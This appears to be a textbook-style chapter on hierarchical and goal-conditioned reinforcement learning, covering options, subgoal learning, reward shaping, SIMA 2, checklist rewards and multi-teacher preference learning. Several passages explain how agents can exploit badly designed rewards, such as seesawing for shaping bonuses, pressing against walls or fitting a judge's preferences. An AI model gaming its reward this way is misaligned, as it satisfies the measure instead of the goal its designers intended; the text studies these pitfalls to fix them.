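A hierarchy of goals can be either a hierarchy of means or an order of priority among ends. Layered control uses a hierarchy of means, in which subgoals serve one final goal. The kitchen robot grasps the mug only to get it into the dishwasher, so if someone else has already loaded it, grasping is pointless. In an order of priority, such as safety before tidiness, each goal matters for its own sake. A reward for the final goal can leave out the subgoals, but strict priorities among ends are hard to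 express in a single reward.

### Options and subgoals

The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the example of a drone whose controller acts every 0.03 seconds. A 30-second mission takes 1,000 actions, and a single reward at the end provides little information about which actions mattered. A policy that decided every three seconds would make only ten decisions in the same mission.

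Richard Sutton, Doina Precup and Satinder Singh introduced the most common way to describe such longer decisions, the *option*, in 1999. Klissarov, Bagaria and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Temporal Structure*, an overview of the field, define an option by three parts:

- a *start condition*, which determines the states in which the option may begin;
- a *policy*, which chooses actions while the option runs;
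- a *stopping condition*, which gives the probability that the option ends in each state.

For the kitchen robot, "grasp the mug" might start whenever the gripper is empty and the mug is within reach, and end once the gripper holds it. A high-level policy picks an option, the robot follows that option until it ends, and the policy picks again.

Many recent systems replace the list of options with one goal-conditioned policy. The upper level outputs a subgoal, such as a position on the floor, and the lower level tries to reach it. *From Connectivity to Rewards* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual version, in which the upper level sets a new subgoal every few steps and the lower level receives a larger reward the closer it gets to the subgoal.

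### One training step at each level

Nachum, Tang and colleagues (2019), in *Why Does Hierarchy (Sometimes) Work So Well in Reinforcement Learning?*, write out the updates for both levels. Suppose the robot has to reach a subgoal $g$ that is 5 metres away, and its next step takes it to 4 metres away. The lower level's reward is the negative distance, −4. Training moves the lower level's estimate for that step towards the target

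$$y_{\text{low}} = -\lVert s_{t+1} - g\rVert + \gamma\, Q_{\text{low}}(s_{t+1}, g, a_{t+1})$$

where $Q_{\text{low}}$ is the estimated total of the lower level's own rewards. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and an estimate of −5.6 for the rest of the way, the target is −4 − 5.04, or −9.04. If the old estimate was −10, the step was better than expected, and the lower level becomes more likely to repeat it.

The upper level learns from a coarser record, which contains the state when it set the subgoal, the subgoal, the state $c$ steps later, and the ordinary rewards in between. Its target is

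$$y_{\text{high}} = \sum_{k=0}^{c-1} r_{t+k} + \gamma\, Q_{\text{high}}(s_{t+c}, g_{t+c})$$

If the robot received no reward in those ten steps but is now in a position where the best next subgoal has an estimated value of 0.8, the target is 0.72. The upper level gets no reward when the robot reaches a subgoal, so a subgoal inside a wall can be a good choice if heading for it takes the robot somewhere useful.

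This target discounts once per decision. Klissarov and colleagues' definition of an option's reward also discounts within each option. If decision $j$ happens at step $t_j$ and lasts $\tau_j$ steps, the high-level return is

$$G = \sum_j \gamma^{t_j} \sum_{k=0}^{\tau_j - 1} \gamma^k\, r_{t_j + k}$$

which is the ordinary return added up in instalments, so the layers leave the final goal unchanged. Discounting once per decision does change it slightly. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward of 1 on the 500th step is worth about 0.007 to an agent without layers and 0.61 to an upper level that decides every ten steps. The larger number is much easier to learn from, but it also makes the upper level more patient than the original goal requires.

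### Why learned hierarchies collapse

A designer can write the options by hand, but an agent that has to learn them while learning the task often ends up with options that are useless as subgoals because they last either a single step or the whole task.

The single-step collapse happens because committing to an option keeps the agent from responding when circumstances change. If a robot following "go to the dishwasher" drops the mug on the way, it finishes the trip empty-handed if it is committed to the option, but goes back for the mug if it reconsiders at every step. Sutton and colleagues showed that, for fixed options, switching whenever another option looks better never lowers the value if the value estimates are right. When the agent is also learning when its options should stop, Klissarov and colleagues warn that it may learn to stop each of them after one step. The upper level then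 chooses every movement, so the hierarchy has no practical effect.

The whole-task collapse can occur when every option trains on the final reward. Once one option gets slightly better at the whole task, switching to another brings no benefit. The upper level picks the better option more often, so it gets more practice and the others fall further behind.

Both outcomes are consistent with maximising reward. In a Markov decision process, some policy that picks one action at a time is always optimal, so reward alone gives the agent no reason to divide the task. Designers have to add one, for example by fixing the length of each option, penalising every switch, or giving each option its own reward. The subgoal scheme above uses fixed lengths and separate rewards. It avoids collapse partly because the agent does not learn how long a subgoal should last.

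Dividing a task badly can be worse than not dividing it at all. Klissarov and colleagues give the example of a robot whose fixed door-opening skill fails on a stuck door that needs an unusual push and jiggle. They also note that finding a hierarchy can take more experience than solving the task directly, so it is worthwhile mainly when the agent can reuse its skills on many tasks.

### Learning on top of a moving target

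The two levels also interfere with each other. Early in training, the lower level controls the robot poorly, so the robot gets stuck against the table when given the subgoal "beside the dishwasher." The upper level learns that this subgoal is worthless. A week later, the lower level can reach the dishwasher easily, but the upper level's records still describe the old result. The same decision in the same state now has a different outcome, which breaks the assumption behind the upper level's learning method.

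Training the levels one after the other would avoid this, but it requires knowing which subgoals the lower level should practise. *Learning Multi-Level Hierarchies with Hindsight* (2017) therefore trains all levels in parallel and applies hindsight relabelling to the upper level's decisions, as the block-stacking agents did to their goals. If the upper level set the dishwasher as the subgoal and the robot reached the table, the method records the table as the subgoal, and this record stays accurate however much the lower level improves.

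The lower level's input can also keep shifting during training. Zhou and Kao (2025) point out in *Flattening Hierarchies with Policy Bootstrapping* that this happens in some systems that describe subgoals in a learned code instead of coordinates, while the code is still changing.

### The exploration explanation from 2019

By 2019, layered agents could solve tasks on which ordinary agents made almost no progress. Nachum and colleagues ran a controlled study to separate the possible reasons. They gave a simulated four-legged robot four tasks. One required it to walk round a U-shaped corridor, another to push an obstacle out of its way, and the other two to push a small block to a target.

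Layered control might help training because the upper level has fewer decisions to evaluate, and those decisions are more meaningful than choosing the torque on a joint. It might also help exploration, because a robot that heads for a random place covers more ground than one that moves its joints at random.

To tell these apart, the researchers trained a second, non-hierarchical *shadow agent* alongside the layered one. It got 70% of its training data from its own attempts and 30% from the layered agent's. If the layers mattered for training, the shadow agent should have lagged behind. It performed about as well as the layered agent on three tasks and slightly worse in the corridor, as long as it learned from the sum of three steps' rewards at a time. An agent that summed rewards in this way but had none of the layered agent's data made almost no progress.

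Nachum and colleagues then tried to collect good training experience without any hierarchy. One method alternated between a policy that pursued the reward and one that walked to random places. Another alternated at random among five policies that all pursued the reward. Each method matched the layered agent on three of the four tasks. They concluded that most of the benefit of hierarchy came from exploration.

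This was a strong result for its time because the researchers tested the explanations separately. But they supplied floor coordinates as subgoals, fixed the length of every decision, and did not test whether skills carried over to new tasks, where reusable subgoals should help most.

### Long tasks learned from recordings

More recent experiments provide a more stringent test of the exploration account by using *offline* learning, in which the agent trains on a fixed set of recordings and never explores. If layers helped only by improving exploration, they should not help in this setting.

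Zhou and Kao compared a layered method called HIQL with a flat (non-hierarchical) policy trained from the same kind of value estimates. They also built SAW, a method that uses subgoals only during training. The table gives success rates for some of their 20 datasets.

| Task | Flat policy | Layered policy (HIQL) | Flat policy trained with subgoals (SAW) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four-legged robot, large maze | 16% | 91% | 90% |
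| Four-legged robot, giant maze | 0% | 65% | 73% |
| Humanoid, large maze | 2% | 49% | 46% |
| Humanoid, giant maze | 0% | 12% | 35% |
| Robot arm, two cubes | 36% | 6% | 40% |
| Robot arm, drawers, buttons and windows | 42% | 38% | 63% |

Layered control helped greatly in the mazes but not at all in these two arm tasks, although HIQL beat the flat policy when controlling the arm from camera images.

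Part of the reason is that a wasted step barely changes the value when the goal is far away. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and a reward of 1 at the goal, wasting one step when the goal is 500 steps away lowers the value by about 0.00007. If a subgoal with the same reward is 25 steps away, a wasted step lowers it by about 0.008, over a hundred times as much. A network's value estimates are usually too imprecise to detect the smaller difference.

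Zhou and Kao found that this explained only part of HIQL's advantage. When they used subgoals only to score actions for a flat policy, success in the four-legged robot's large maze rose to 55%, still far below HIQL. They attribute the rest of the gap to the recordings, in which a step is usually a sensible way to reach wherever the robot was soon afterwards, but rarely the best step towards a random distant place. HIQL's lower level trains only on nearby goals, so it has many more good examples.

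SAW first trains a policy on nearby goals in this way. It then trains one flat policy for distant goals to imitate the first, giving more weight to subgoals that make progress towards the final goal. At test time nothing sets subgoals, yet the robot does as well as or better than the one with layered control in most of these tasks. Subgoals can help in training even when the finished agent has none, so success on a long task is weak evidence that an agent uses subgoals.

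More data doesn't remove the need for shorter horizons. In *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable*, Park, Frans and colleagues (2025) trained on up to a billion recorded steps, a thousand times the usual amount, on four very hard simulated robot tasks. Standard methods levelled off far below full success, even with a network of 591 million parameters. Each value estimate relies on the one after it, so small errors accumulate. Adding up several steps' rewards before using the next estimate reduced this problem on many tasks without a hierarchy. For rearranging eight cubes, however, success stayed near zero unless the policy had two levels. Only the paper's own layered methods, which shortened the horizons of both the value estimates and the policy, made real progress on all four tasks, though they mastered only part of the work.

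The results from 2026 are similarly mixed. In *Offline RL with Hierarchical Action Chunking* (2026), flat methods failed almost completely in giant mazes that the layered method could handle, but a competing method without layers did better on a puzzle and on a task with several household objects. *Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* (2026) reports that planning at two time scales performed better on long tasks than planning at one, with up to three times less computation. On a real robot, the best layered system in *What Matters in Orchestrating Robot Policies* (2026) put 12 of 15 pieces of fruit in the right place, compared with 9 for a carelessly designed layered system and 3 for a flat policy. The test was small, but the gap between the two layered systems supports the general point that how well a task is divided matters, as well as whether it is divided at all.

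*Hierarchical Behaviour Spaces* (2026) says that flat methods remain the usual choice for reinforcement learning agents. Its layered agent made unusually consistent progress in NetHack, a long and difficult dungeon game. But the designers had written several reward functions in advance, and the upper level only had to choose how to mix them.

### When a reward for subgoals corrupts the goal

In the two-level scheme, the subgoal reward goes only to the lower level, and the upper level still learns from the final reward. If a designer adds the two rewards together, the agent can learn to collect subgoal rewards without getting closer to the final goal. In Abel and Ho's example, a marathon runner earns a bonus for beating yesterday's time and loses nothing for slipping back, so the runner can keep earning bonuses by alternating slow and fast days.

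Suppose the runner takes either 240 or 230 minutes, starts at 240, and earns 10 points for each improvement. With $\gamma = 0.9$, improving once and staying fast earns 10 points. Improving every other day and slowing down in between earns $10 + 8.1 + 6.6 + \dots$, or about 52.6. Even if steady training also led to a race worth 30 points after discounting, the runner would earn more by skipping the race and alternating between the two times forever.

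Ng and colleagues' fix, *potential-based shaping*, charges for slipping back by exactly the right amount, because the bonus is a difference of potentials:

$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Let the potential be 0 for a slow runner and 10 for a fast one. Getting faster now earns $0.9 \times 10 - 0 = 9$, and getting slower loses 10. The seesawing runner gains 9 on the first day and loses 10 on the second, which discounts to 9, so the cycle earns nothing. A runner who gets fast and stays fast also gains 9, then loses 1 point a day, which adds up to 9 after discounting, so every training plan ends up with the same total bonus.

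The reason is that the potentials in between cancel:

$$\sum_{k=0}^{n-1} \gamma^k F(s_k, s_{k+1}) = \gamma^n\,\Phi(s_n) - \Phi(s_0)$$

Over an endless run with bounded potentials, the first term on the right shrinks to 0. In a run that ends, the designer has to set the final state's potential to 0, or the agent can gain extra reward by ending in a high-potential state. This leaves $-\Phi(s_0)$, which depends only on the starting state. The bonus therefore can't change which policy is best, though a badly chosen potential may slow learning.

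Many layered systems don't have this protection. They commonly base the lower level's reward on straight-line distance to the subgoal, but Zhang (2025), in *Towards better dense rewards in Reinforcement Learning Applications*, notes that there is rarely a straight path. If the subgoal is just behind a wall, the robot may collect more reward by pressing against the wall than by walking away to find the door.

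Zhang and colleagues address this with a network that estimates how easily the robot can get from one state to another. They use the estimates to correct the lower level's reward and to give the upper level a bonus for choosing subgoals that are easy to reach from the current state. The method improved success rates on a range of simulated tasks. But the upper level's bonus is not a difference of potentials, so it doesn't cancel out over time. The upper level could keep collecting the bonus by choosing easy subgoals without getting any closer to the final goal, and this stops being worthwhile only if the bonus has a small enough weight.

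### Subgoals inside a sequence model

The designers of all these systems built in the two levels. In *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning*, Kobayashi, Schimpf and colleagues (2025) looked for subgoals in a network without built-in levels. The network was an *autoregressive model*, which predicts the next item in a sequence from the items before it, as a language model does with words. It predicted the next action in recordings of expert agents. The recordings didn't include rewards or say what the experts were trying to do.

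The experts visited coloured squares in a particular order, avoiding walls and the wrong colours. In one environment, they moved around a 7-by-7 grid with eight colours. In the other, they controlled the eight joints of a four-legged robot in a smaller grid with four colours. Each subgoal was a single colour for the robot and a fixed pair of colours in the 7-by-7 grid, such as colour 0 followed by colour 1.

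Each environment had 16 training tasks with three subgoals each and one longer test task, which had six subgoals in the grid and four for the robot. No two consecutive subgoals in a test task were consecutive in any training task, so the agent couldn't succeed by copying how it had moved from one subgoal to the next in training. The agent received a reward of 1 for completing the whole sequence and 0 otherwise, and a wrong colour ended the attempt.

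In the grid, the researchers first trained simple classifiers to identify the expert's current subgoal from the model's internal activity. The classifiers became more accurate as the model saw more of the expert's behaviour. To check that the model could also use this information, the researchers trained a small adjustment for each subgoal, which changed the activity in the model's middle layers. Switching on the adjustment for "blue", for example, made the robot walk to the blue square. Switching on the right adjustments in the right order gave a high success rate on the test tasks, with no further training of the model.

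That experiment relied on labels for the subgoals. The next one removed them. A second network, the *metacontroller*, learned to produce the adjustments itself by helping the frozen model to predict the experts' actions. At each step it sets a code $z_t$ by mixing a new proposal $\tilde z_t$ with the previous code:

$$z_t = \beta_t\, \tilde z_t + (1-\beta_t)\, z_{t-1}$$

When the switch $\beta_t$ is near 0, the old code stays in use, and when it is near 1, a new code replaces it. Training limited how much information the codes could carry but did not directly penalize switching. Even so, the switch stayed near 0 most of the time and jumped to 1 almost exactly when the expert moved on to a new subgoal. Each code had become something like an option, with its own behaviour and stopping point.

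Finally, the researchers used reinforcement learning to train a policy to choose the codes, leaving everything else fixed. Choosing among four subgoals six times gives 4,096 sequences, few enough to search by trial and error. When choosing single actions instead, the pretrained model had about a one-in-a-million chance of completing a test task.

The new policy reached a high success rate in both environments. None of the alternatives learned the task within a million attempts:

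- fine-tuning the model's actions directly with GRPO, a standard method for language models;
- CompILE, an earlier method that also finds subgoals in unlabelled recordings;
- a metacontroller that had to choose a new code at every step;
- a metacontroller trained together with the model instead of on top of a frozen one.

The last two failures are the most informative. The metacontroller without lasting codes succeeded fairly often at the start, but it couldn't learn from its successes, presumably because credit for each one was spread over too many choices. Joint training usually produced the whole-task collapse, with a single switch at the beginning. Freezing the model prevented this and also gave the upper level a fixed target.

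The experiment is good evidence that a network can learn to represent subgoals just by predicting behaviour, but weaker evidence that hierarchy arises by itself. The experts' tasks consisted of subgoals, so the structure was already in the data, and the metacontroller has a built-in mechanism for maintaining a decision. Kobayashi and colleagues themselves urge caution because the setting was so controlled. The agent also received no description of the new goal, so it had to discover the order of the colours by trial and error, whereas a person could start walking after hearing the order once.

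### Whether the subgoals resemble people's

In the experiments on human planning, people chose subgoals that many routes pass through, and their choices reflected both planning effort and route length. Most of the learned subgoals are chosen differently. HIQL learns to predict a state a fixed number of steps ahead, so its subgoal might be a doorway or a spot in the middle of a corridor. The robots in Nachum and colleagues' study got a new subgoal every ten steps, whether or not they had reached the last one.

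Some methods look for bottlenecks, but their resemblance to human subgoals comes from the criterion the designer chose. *Skill chaining*, another method in Klissarov and colleagues' overview, is closer to human reasoning. The agent first learns a skill that reaches the final goal from nearby. The states from which that skill works become the subgoal for a second skill, and so on back to the start. A hungry person reasons in the same direction, from eating to cooking to buying ingredients. However, the agent has to reach the final goal by some other means before it can start the chain, while a person can work out the steps in advance.

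A person's subgoals also specify only a few things. "Have the ingredients" is satisfied wherever the bags are and whatever the weather. Klissarov and colleagues point out that skill chaining instead drives every state variable into a certain range, and they suggest that future versions should control only some of them. The subgoals in Kobayashi and colleagues' model are closer to a person's, since "go to blue" works wherever the blue square is. But they match the subgoals of the artificial experts that produced the recordings. It is untested whether the same method would find human subgoals in recordings of people, who may divide the same task in different ways.

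## Agents that take goals in language or set their own

The block-stacking agents can't accept a goal that uses a relation missing from their list of predicates, and the office agents can't attempt "bring tea". Agents that take goals in ordinary language don't have this limit on their input, since anyone can type a sentence about tea. Whether they do what the sentence means depends on their training, and much of recent agents' training is predicting text that people wrote.

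### How a sentence reaches the policy

A goal-conditioned policy $\pi(a \mid s, g)$ works the same way when $g$ is a sentence. Software splits the sentence into words or pieces of words, and the network turns each piece into a list of numbers, which it processes together with the agent's observations. *SIMA 2* (SIMA Team, Google DeepMind, 2025) describes such an agent, which plays video games and sees them only through the picture on the screen. Its prompt contains the current instruction and recent video frames, and a simple program converts part of its text output into key presses and mouse movements.

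Reinforcement learning still needs a numerical reward, so *Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* defines a goal as a pair, $g = (z_g, R_g)$. The policy receives $z_g$, an encoding of the goal, and $R_g$ is a function that measures progress towards it. SIMA 2's training tasks follow this pattern. Each has a starting position in a game, a written instruction and a verification function, and the agent earns reward when the function confirms success.

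An agent can receive a richly structured goal but learn from a much simpler one, because the instruction and the verification function need not match. Suppose the kitchen robot is told to "put the mug in the dishwasher without waking the baby", but the verification function checks only whether the mug is in the dishwasher. The robot then earns the same reward whether or not it wakes the baby, so training gives it no incentive to follow the second half of the instruction.

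### Early tests of new combinations

The first language-conditioned agents learned their words from scratch. An agent built by Felix Hill and colleagues generalised to new objects but not to new negations, plausibly because "find a cup" only requires matching a word to a picture, while "find something that isn't a cup" requires approaching something that doesn't match the word. An agent that has practised negation with only a few words can memorise what to approach after each one instead of learning this rule.

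SIMA 1, the 2024 predecessor of SIMA 2, followed hundreds of short instructions such as "go to the campfire" across several games. It used pretrained networks for vision but learned language from scratch, so its vocabulary was limited to the words in its training recordings. It also struggled to apply a familiar word to an unfamiliar picture. In ASKA, a Viking survival game it had not trained on, it could do little more than open the map or pick up an object right beside it. In Minecraft it completed only two kinds of task.

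### Unseen instructions in unfamiliar games

SIMA 2 starts from Gemini Flash-Lite, a small version of Google's Gemini model already trained on large amounts of text and images. The SIMA Team then trained it to imitate people playing games. In some recordings, players described their own actions afterwards. In others, one person gave instructions while another played, so the instruction always came before the behaviour. The team added a smaller set of examples in which a larger Gemini model had written reasoning and dialogue to match the play. Finally, the team trained the model with reinforcement learning.

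In the games it trained on, SIMA 2 succeeded about twice as often as SIMA 1 and came close to experienced human players. The time limits slightly favored the agent, because some tasks allowed only three seconds and people did better without a limit. SIMA 2 was weaker at gathering resources and combat.

The unfamiliar games are a better test of generalisation. SIMA 2 beat SIMA 1 by more than 10 percentage points in both ASKA and Minecraft, and it completed tasks in 26 of 50 Minecraft categories. On a sample of the same tasks, people who had never played these games succeeded on about 32% of first attempts in ASKA and 19% in Minecraft. The SIMA Team warns against drawing strong conclusions from the comparison, because people more often ran out of time while the agent more often explored badly. People also improved after two or three tasks.

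SIMA 2 could interpret some instructions unlike any in its game data. When told to go to the house "colored like a ripe tomato", it worked out that this meant the red one. It followed instructions in French, German and Mandarin, although all its game recordings were in English, and took an axe emoji followed by a tree emoji to mean chopping down a tree. It also carried out an instruction to go to the second floor, turn left into a particular room and fetch an object at the end of the hall. These are demonstrations without success rates, so they don't show how reliably the agent can do such things.

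In the scored tests of sequences, the agent received each instruction only after completing the previous one, whereas the human players got the whole list at the start. This made the tests easier for the agent, so a high score is little evidence that it can keep an ordered goal in mind. Some tests had a stricter and more informative rule under which the agent failed if it performed too many actions after finishing, so it had to recognise that the goal was complete and stop.

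### Tasks that take hours

SIMA 2 has a short memory because a longer one would slow its reactions, and the SIMA Team lists very long tasks among its weaknesses. To address this, the team uses the two-level arrangement from hierarchical reinforcement learning, with sentences as subgoals. A larger Gemini model takes the recent video as input, writes an instruction every few steps and keeps a written summary of progress. Given a diagram of how to build a campfire, the combined system gathered the materials, found the right menu and placed the fire. The larger model tracks most of the goal's structure, much as the automaton does in StructLTL.

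Language models that write and run code work on longer tasks. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), from the evaluation organisation METR, introduced the 50% time horizon, which is how long humans take to do the tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. OpenAI's o3 model had a horizon of about 110 minutes, and the horizon of the best models had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. By November 2026, METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that such abilities had become harder to measure as they grew.

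OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) examines how coding agents perform in the company's own research. The table gives the estimated share of tasks that agents completed without human help, as reported in EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026).

| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

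Work of this length almost always involves subgoals that nobody spelled out, so these figures are strong evidence that agents can now pursue extended goals stated in words. But success also varied with the type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that runs finished models. Hours of human effort are therefore a poor guide to how complicated a goal is. A short program may have to satisfy ten conditions at once, while a run that takes all afternoon to monitor may involve one simple condition. The success rates don't show whether a failed agent lost track of a requirement or lacked the skill to meet it.

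### Turning a checklist into a reward

A verification function can check whether a character has gathered wood, but not easily whether an essay is good. For tasks like writing an essay, researchers often use another language model as a judge. The judge may answer a *checklist* of yes-or-no questions or follow a *rubric* that describes what different scores mean. SIMA 2's judge, for example, uses a rubric to score a video of the agent's play from 0 to 100, taking into account whether the agent completed the task and whether it avoided unnecessary actions.

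The usual way to turn a checklist into a reward is a weighted sum. If $c_i$ is 1 when the text meets criterion $i$ and 0 otherwise, the reward is $\sum_i w_i c_i$. *EvoIdeator* (2026), from researchers at Huawei and Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam, tries to respect priorities as well. Its language model, with 4 billion parameters, reads a research question and a summary of earlier work, then writes a research proposal. A judge applies nine criteria:

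- *Primary*: the proposal builds on established work, is feasible, states a specific problem, plans for risks and has a method that can test its claim.
- *Secondary*: the proposal has the right layout, is well written, is innovative and keeps to the length limits.

If $p$ is the number of primary criteria met and $s$ the number of secondary ones, the reward is

$$r = \begin{cases} p & \text{if } p \ge 4 \\ p + s & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

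The secondary criteria are meant to provide some encouragement early in training and stop counting once the science is nearly right. Four imaginary drafts show that this reward isn't lexicographic (strictly putting primary criteria first), although the paper calls it that. For comparison, the last column gives $5p + s$, a score that does put the primary criteria first.

| Draft | Primary met | Secondary met | EvoIdeator's reward | $5p + s$ |
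|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: meets every criterion | 5 | 4 | 5 | 29 |
| B: sound science, poor presentation | 5 | 0 | 5 | 25 |
| C: polished, but infeasible and with no plan for risks | 3 | 4 | 7 | 19 |
| D: the same as C, but feasible | 4 | 4 | 4 | 24 |

Draft C gets the highest reward, although it fails two primary criteria. Making it feasible turns it into Draft D and cuts the reward from 7 to 4.

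Training would reinforce this mistake. The model writes a draft, receives criticism and revises it, and its return is the sum of the rewards for both versions. The algorithm compares several attempts at the same question by subtracting their average return from each one:

$$A_j = R_j - \frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G} R_i$$

Suppose two attempts both begin with draft C. One leaves it unchanged and earns 7 + 7 = 14. The other fixes everything, producing draft A, and earns 7 + 5 = 12. The average is 13, so the first attempt gets +1 and the second gets −1. The algorithm applies that number to every word of the attempt, so the words of the revision that changed nothing become more likely and the words of the one that fixed everything become less likely.

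This may have happened less often than the example suggests. On the test questions, the trained model's first drafts stated a specific problem 6% of the time and planned for risks 3% of the time. A draft that meets four primary criteria must meet at least one of those two, so at most 9% of first drafts could have qualified for the priority rule. For the rest, the reward was the number of criteria met. *EvoIdeator* attributes the model's weak scores on innovation and length to the priority rule, but the rule applied to too few first drafts to explain much about those scores.

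The score $5p + s$ ranks any two finished drafts correctly, because one extra primary criterion outweighs all four secondary ones. But a language model's drafts vary, so training on the average score wouldn't enforce strict priority for the primary criteria, as Skalse and Abate's theorem implies.

### What the sum discards

EvoIdeator's reward alone doesn't show which criterion the model should work on, because nine yes-or-no answers have 512 possible patterns and the reward has only eight possible values. A reward of 4 could come from any of 201 patterns. A proposal with that reward might meet almost every criterion, like draft D, or it might have a good layout, fluent prose, a new idea and the right length but no scientific merit.

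*EvoIdeator* restores some of the structured information lost in the reward by adding written criticism to the model's input. For each failed criterion, the judge quotes the faulty passage, describes the problem and suggests a correction, all of which the model receives before revising. Scores rose sharply from first draft to revision with this feedback, but barely changed when the model had to correct itself without any.

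The results also show that meeting several constraints at once is hard. The table gives the share of 96 test proposals that met each criterion after one revision. It omits layout, which was correct in nearly every proposal.

| | Untrained 4-billion-parameter model | EvoIdeator | DeepSeek-V3.2 | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Builds on established work | 94% | 99% | 91% | 91% |
| Feasible | 25% | 31% | 54% | 53% |
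| Specific problem | 91% | 94% | 90% | 90% |
| Plans for risks | 19% | 35% | 30% | 16% |
| Testable method | 39% | 58% | 72% | 48% |
| Well written | 92% | 99% | 88% | 97% |
| Innovative | 41% | 47% | 42% | 60% |
| Right length | 33% | 18% | 25% | 50% |

Only 18% of EvoIdeator's revised proposals had the right length, so at most 18% can have met all nine criteria. Before revision, 37% had the right length, so fixing the other problems probably made many proposals too long. The paper's claim that its small model outperforms much larger ones on key criteria holds for only some of the results. DeepSeek-V3.2 met more primary criteria on average (3.4 against 3.2), and Gemini 3 Flash met the most criteria overall. DeepSeek-V3.2 also assigned these scores, and *EvoIdeator* warns that language models tend to favour their own writing. No human experts rated the proposals.

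### Keeping several rewards apart

A designer can also postpone adding up the scores. *LEMUR* (Adikari, Peng and colleagues, 2026) does this for agents that learn from several teachers with different preferences. Each teacher watches pairs of short clips and says which is better. For a simulated two-legged runner called the cheetah, one teacher prefers fast running and the other prefers a slow, energy-saving gait.

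The method fits a separate reward function to each teacher's answers with the Bradley–Terry model, a standard model of choice. If the rewards in two clips add up to $u_1$ and $u_2$, the probability that the teacher prefers the first is

$$P(\text{first preferred}) = \frac{e^{u_1}}{e^{u_1} + e^{u_2}}$$

This equation shows why pooling the teachers' answers works badly. If one teacher always picks the faster clip and the other always picks the slower one, the faster clip is chosen half the time. The best fit is then $u_1 = u_2$, so the learned reward doesn't distinguish fast movement from slow. Fitting a separate function for each teacher preserves both preferences.

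LEMUR then trains six policies, each on its own weighted sum of the teachers' rewards, and adjusts the weights to spread the policies across the possible compromises. All six share their past experience, and LEMUR recalculates the rewards for it whenever the reward functions change. At the end, a user picks the policy whose compromise they like best.

Adikari and colleagues tested this on a simulated lunar lander, two running robots and a robot arm that closes a drawer. Agents trained on pooled answers or on the average of the learned rewards made almost no progress. LEMUR also did better than three more sophisticated methods and came closest to the performance of an agent trained on the teachers' true rewards.

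Part of LEMUR's advantage comes from the scoring, which gives each teacher the result of the policy that suits that teacher best. LEMUR can offer the two teachers different policies, while a method with one policy has to suit both with the same behaviour. The fairest comparison is with PbMORL, an earlier method that also had six policies but learned one shared reward model from all the answers. Hypervolume measures how good a set of policies is across the whole range of trade-offs. LEMUR's hypervolume was about 60% larger than PbMORL's on a one-legged hopping robot, but the two were within one standard deviation on the other three tasks.

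Most of the teachers in these experiments were programs. In one test with people, two of the researchers each compared 200 pairs of clips, which took under half an hour. Those comparisons were enough to produce a bounding gait for one researcher and a low crouch for the other. LEMUR's policy was in between.

LEMUR keeps a vector of rewards, but each policy maximises a single weighted sum of those rewards. LEMUR therefore can't directly represent strict priorities or the goal of making the worst case as good as possible. Its practical advantage is that the designer doesn't have to settle the trade-off before training. The experiments involved physical control, so they don't show that the method would work for language models.

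Both LEMUR and ordinary preference learning require a teacher to choose between two behaviours. *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (Drago, Mussi and colleagues, 2026) also lets the teacher answer that the two are equally good or incomparable. Allowing incomparable behaviours drops completeness, the first condition Bowling and colleagues require for a scalar reward.

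In the model, the probability of each answer depends on how much the two behaviours differ on each objective. With typical settings, if one driver is 4 points better than another on both speed and safety, the model predicts a 94% chance that the teacher prefers the better driver. If the first driver is instead 4 points better on speed but 4 points worse on safety, the model predicts a 98% chance that the teacher answers "incomparable". A single reward would treat the second case as a tie, although the teacher is far from indifferent.

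This approach makes the learning problem harder. Drago and colleagues proved that no model with this sensible pattern of answers can make the fitting problem convex, so an algorithm may settle on a poor solution. Someone also has to specify the number of objectives. The work is theoretical, and it suggests a way to learn structured preferences that people don't combine into a score.

### Agents that set their own goals

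In the experiments so far, someone other than the agent chooses the goal. Cédric Colas, Pierre-Yves Oudeyer and their colleagues want to build *autotelic* agents, from the Greek words for "self" and "goal", which invent their own goals and learn to achieve them. They take children as their model because children spend much of their time on problems that nobody set for them.

*Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* separates rewards for gaining knowledge, such as a bonus for seeing something unexpected, from rewards for gaining competence. An agent can earn knowledge rewards without representing a goal, so curiosity alone doesn't make it autotelic. To earn competence rewards, it has to generate a goal, pursue it and judge its own progress, so it needs to produce both $z_g$ and $R_g$. A designer can make an ordinary goal-conditioned agent autotelic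 by moving the goal generator inside it.

Language models are convenient goal generators because they can propose tasks that a person would find sensible. The SIMA Team used one Gemini model to set tasks for SIMA 2 in ASKA and another to score the attempts, then trained the agent on its own scored experience. The task setter could identify the agent's weak skills and assign more practice on them.

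The team first tried this with a fixed list of tasks, such as gathering berries or putting out a campfire. At the start, SIMA 2 reached the judge's pass mark of 50 on fewer than a quarter of them. After several rounds it passed them all, and its average score exceeded that of experienced human players. The same judge provided both the training reward and the final scores, so the agent may have learned partly what that judge rewards. A second experiment trained the agent with the task setter. A person then directed the trained agent through the game, and it built a shelter within an hour, getting much further than the original SIMA 2.

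In a third experiment, the agent practised in city scenes that another model, Genie 3, generated as the agent moved. It then did better on most tasks in natural landscapes, where it had not practised.

The system as a whole sets its own goals, but the agent that acts receives instructions from a separate model, which follows a prompt that people wrote. We could call the combination autotelic, but we can't use it to judge whether reinforcement learning can lead an agent to invent structured goals, because the goal generator had learned from human text before it was used in the game.

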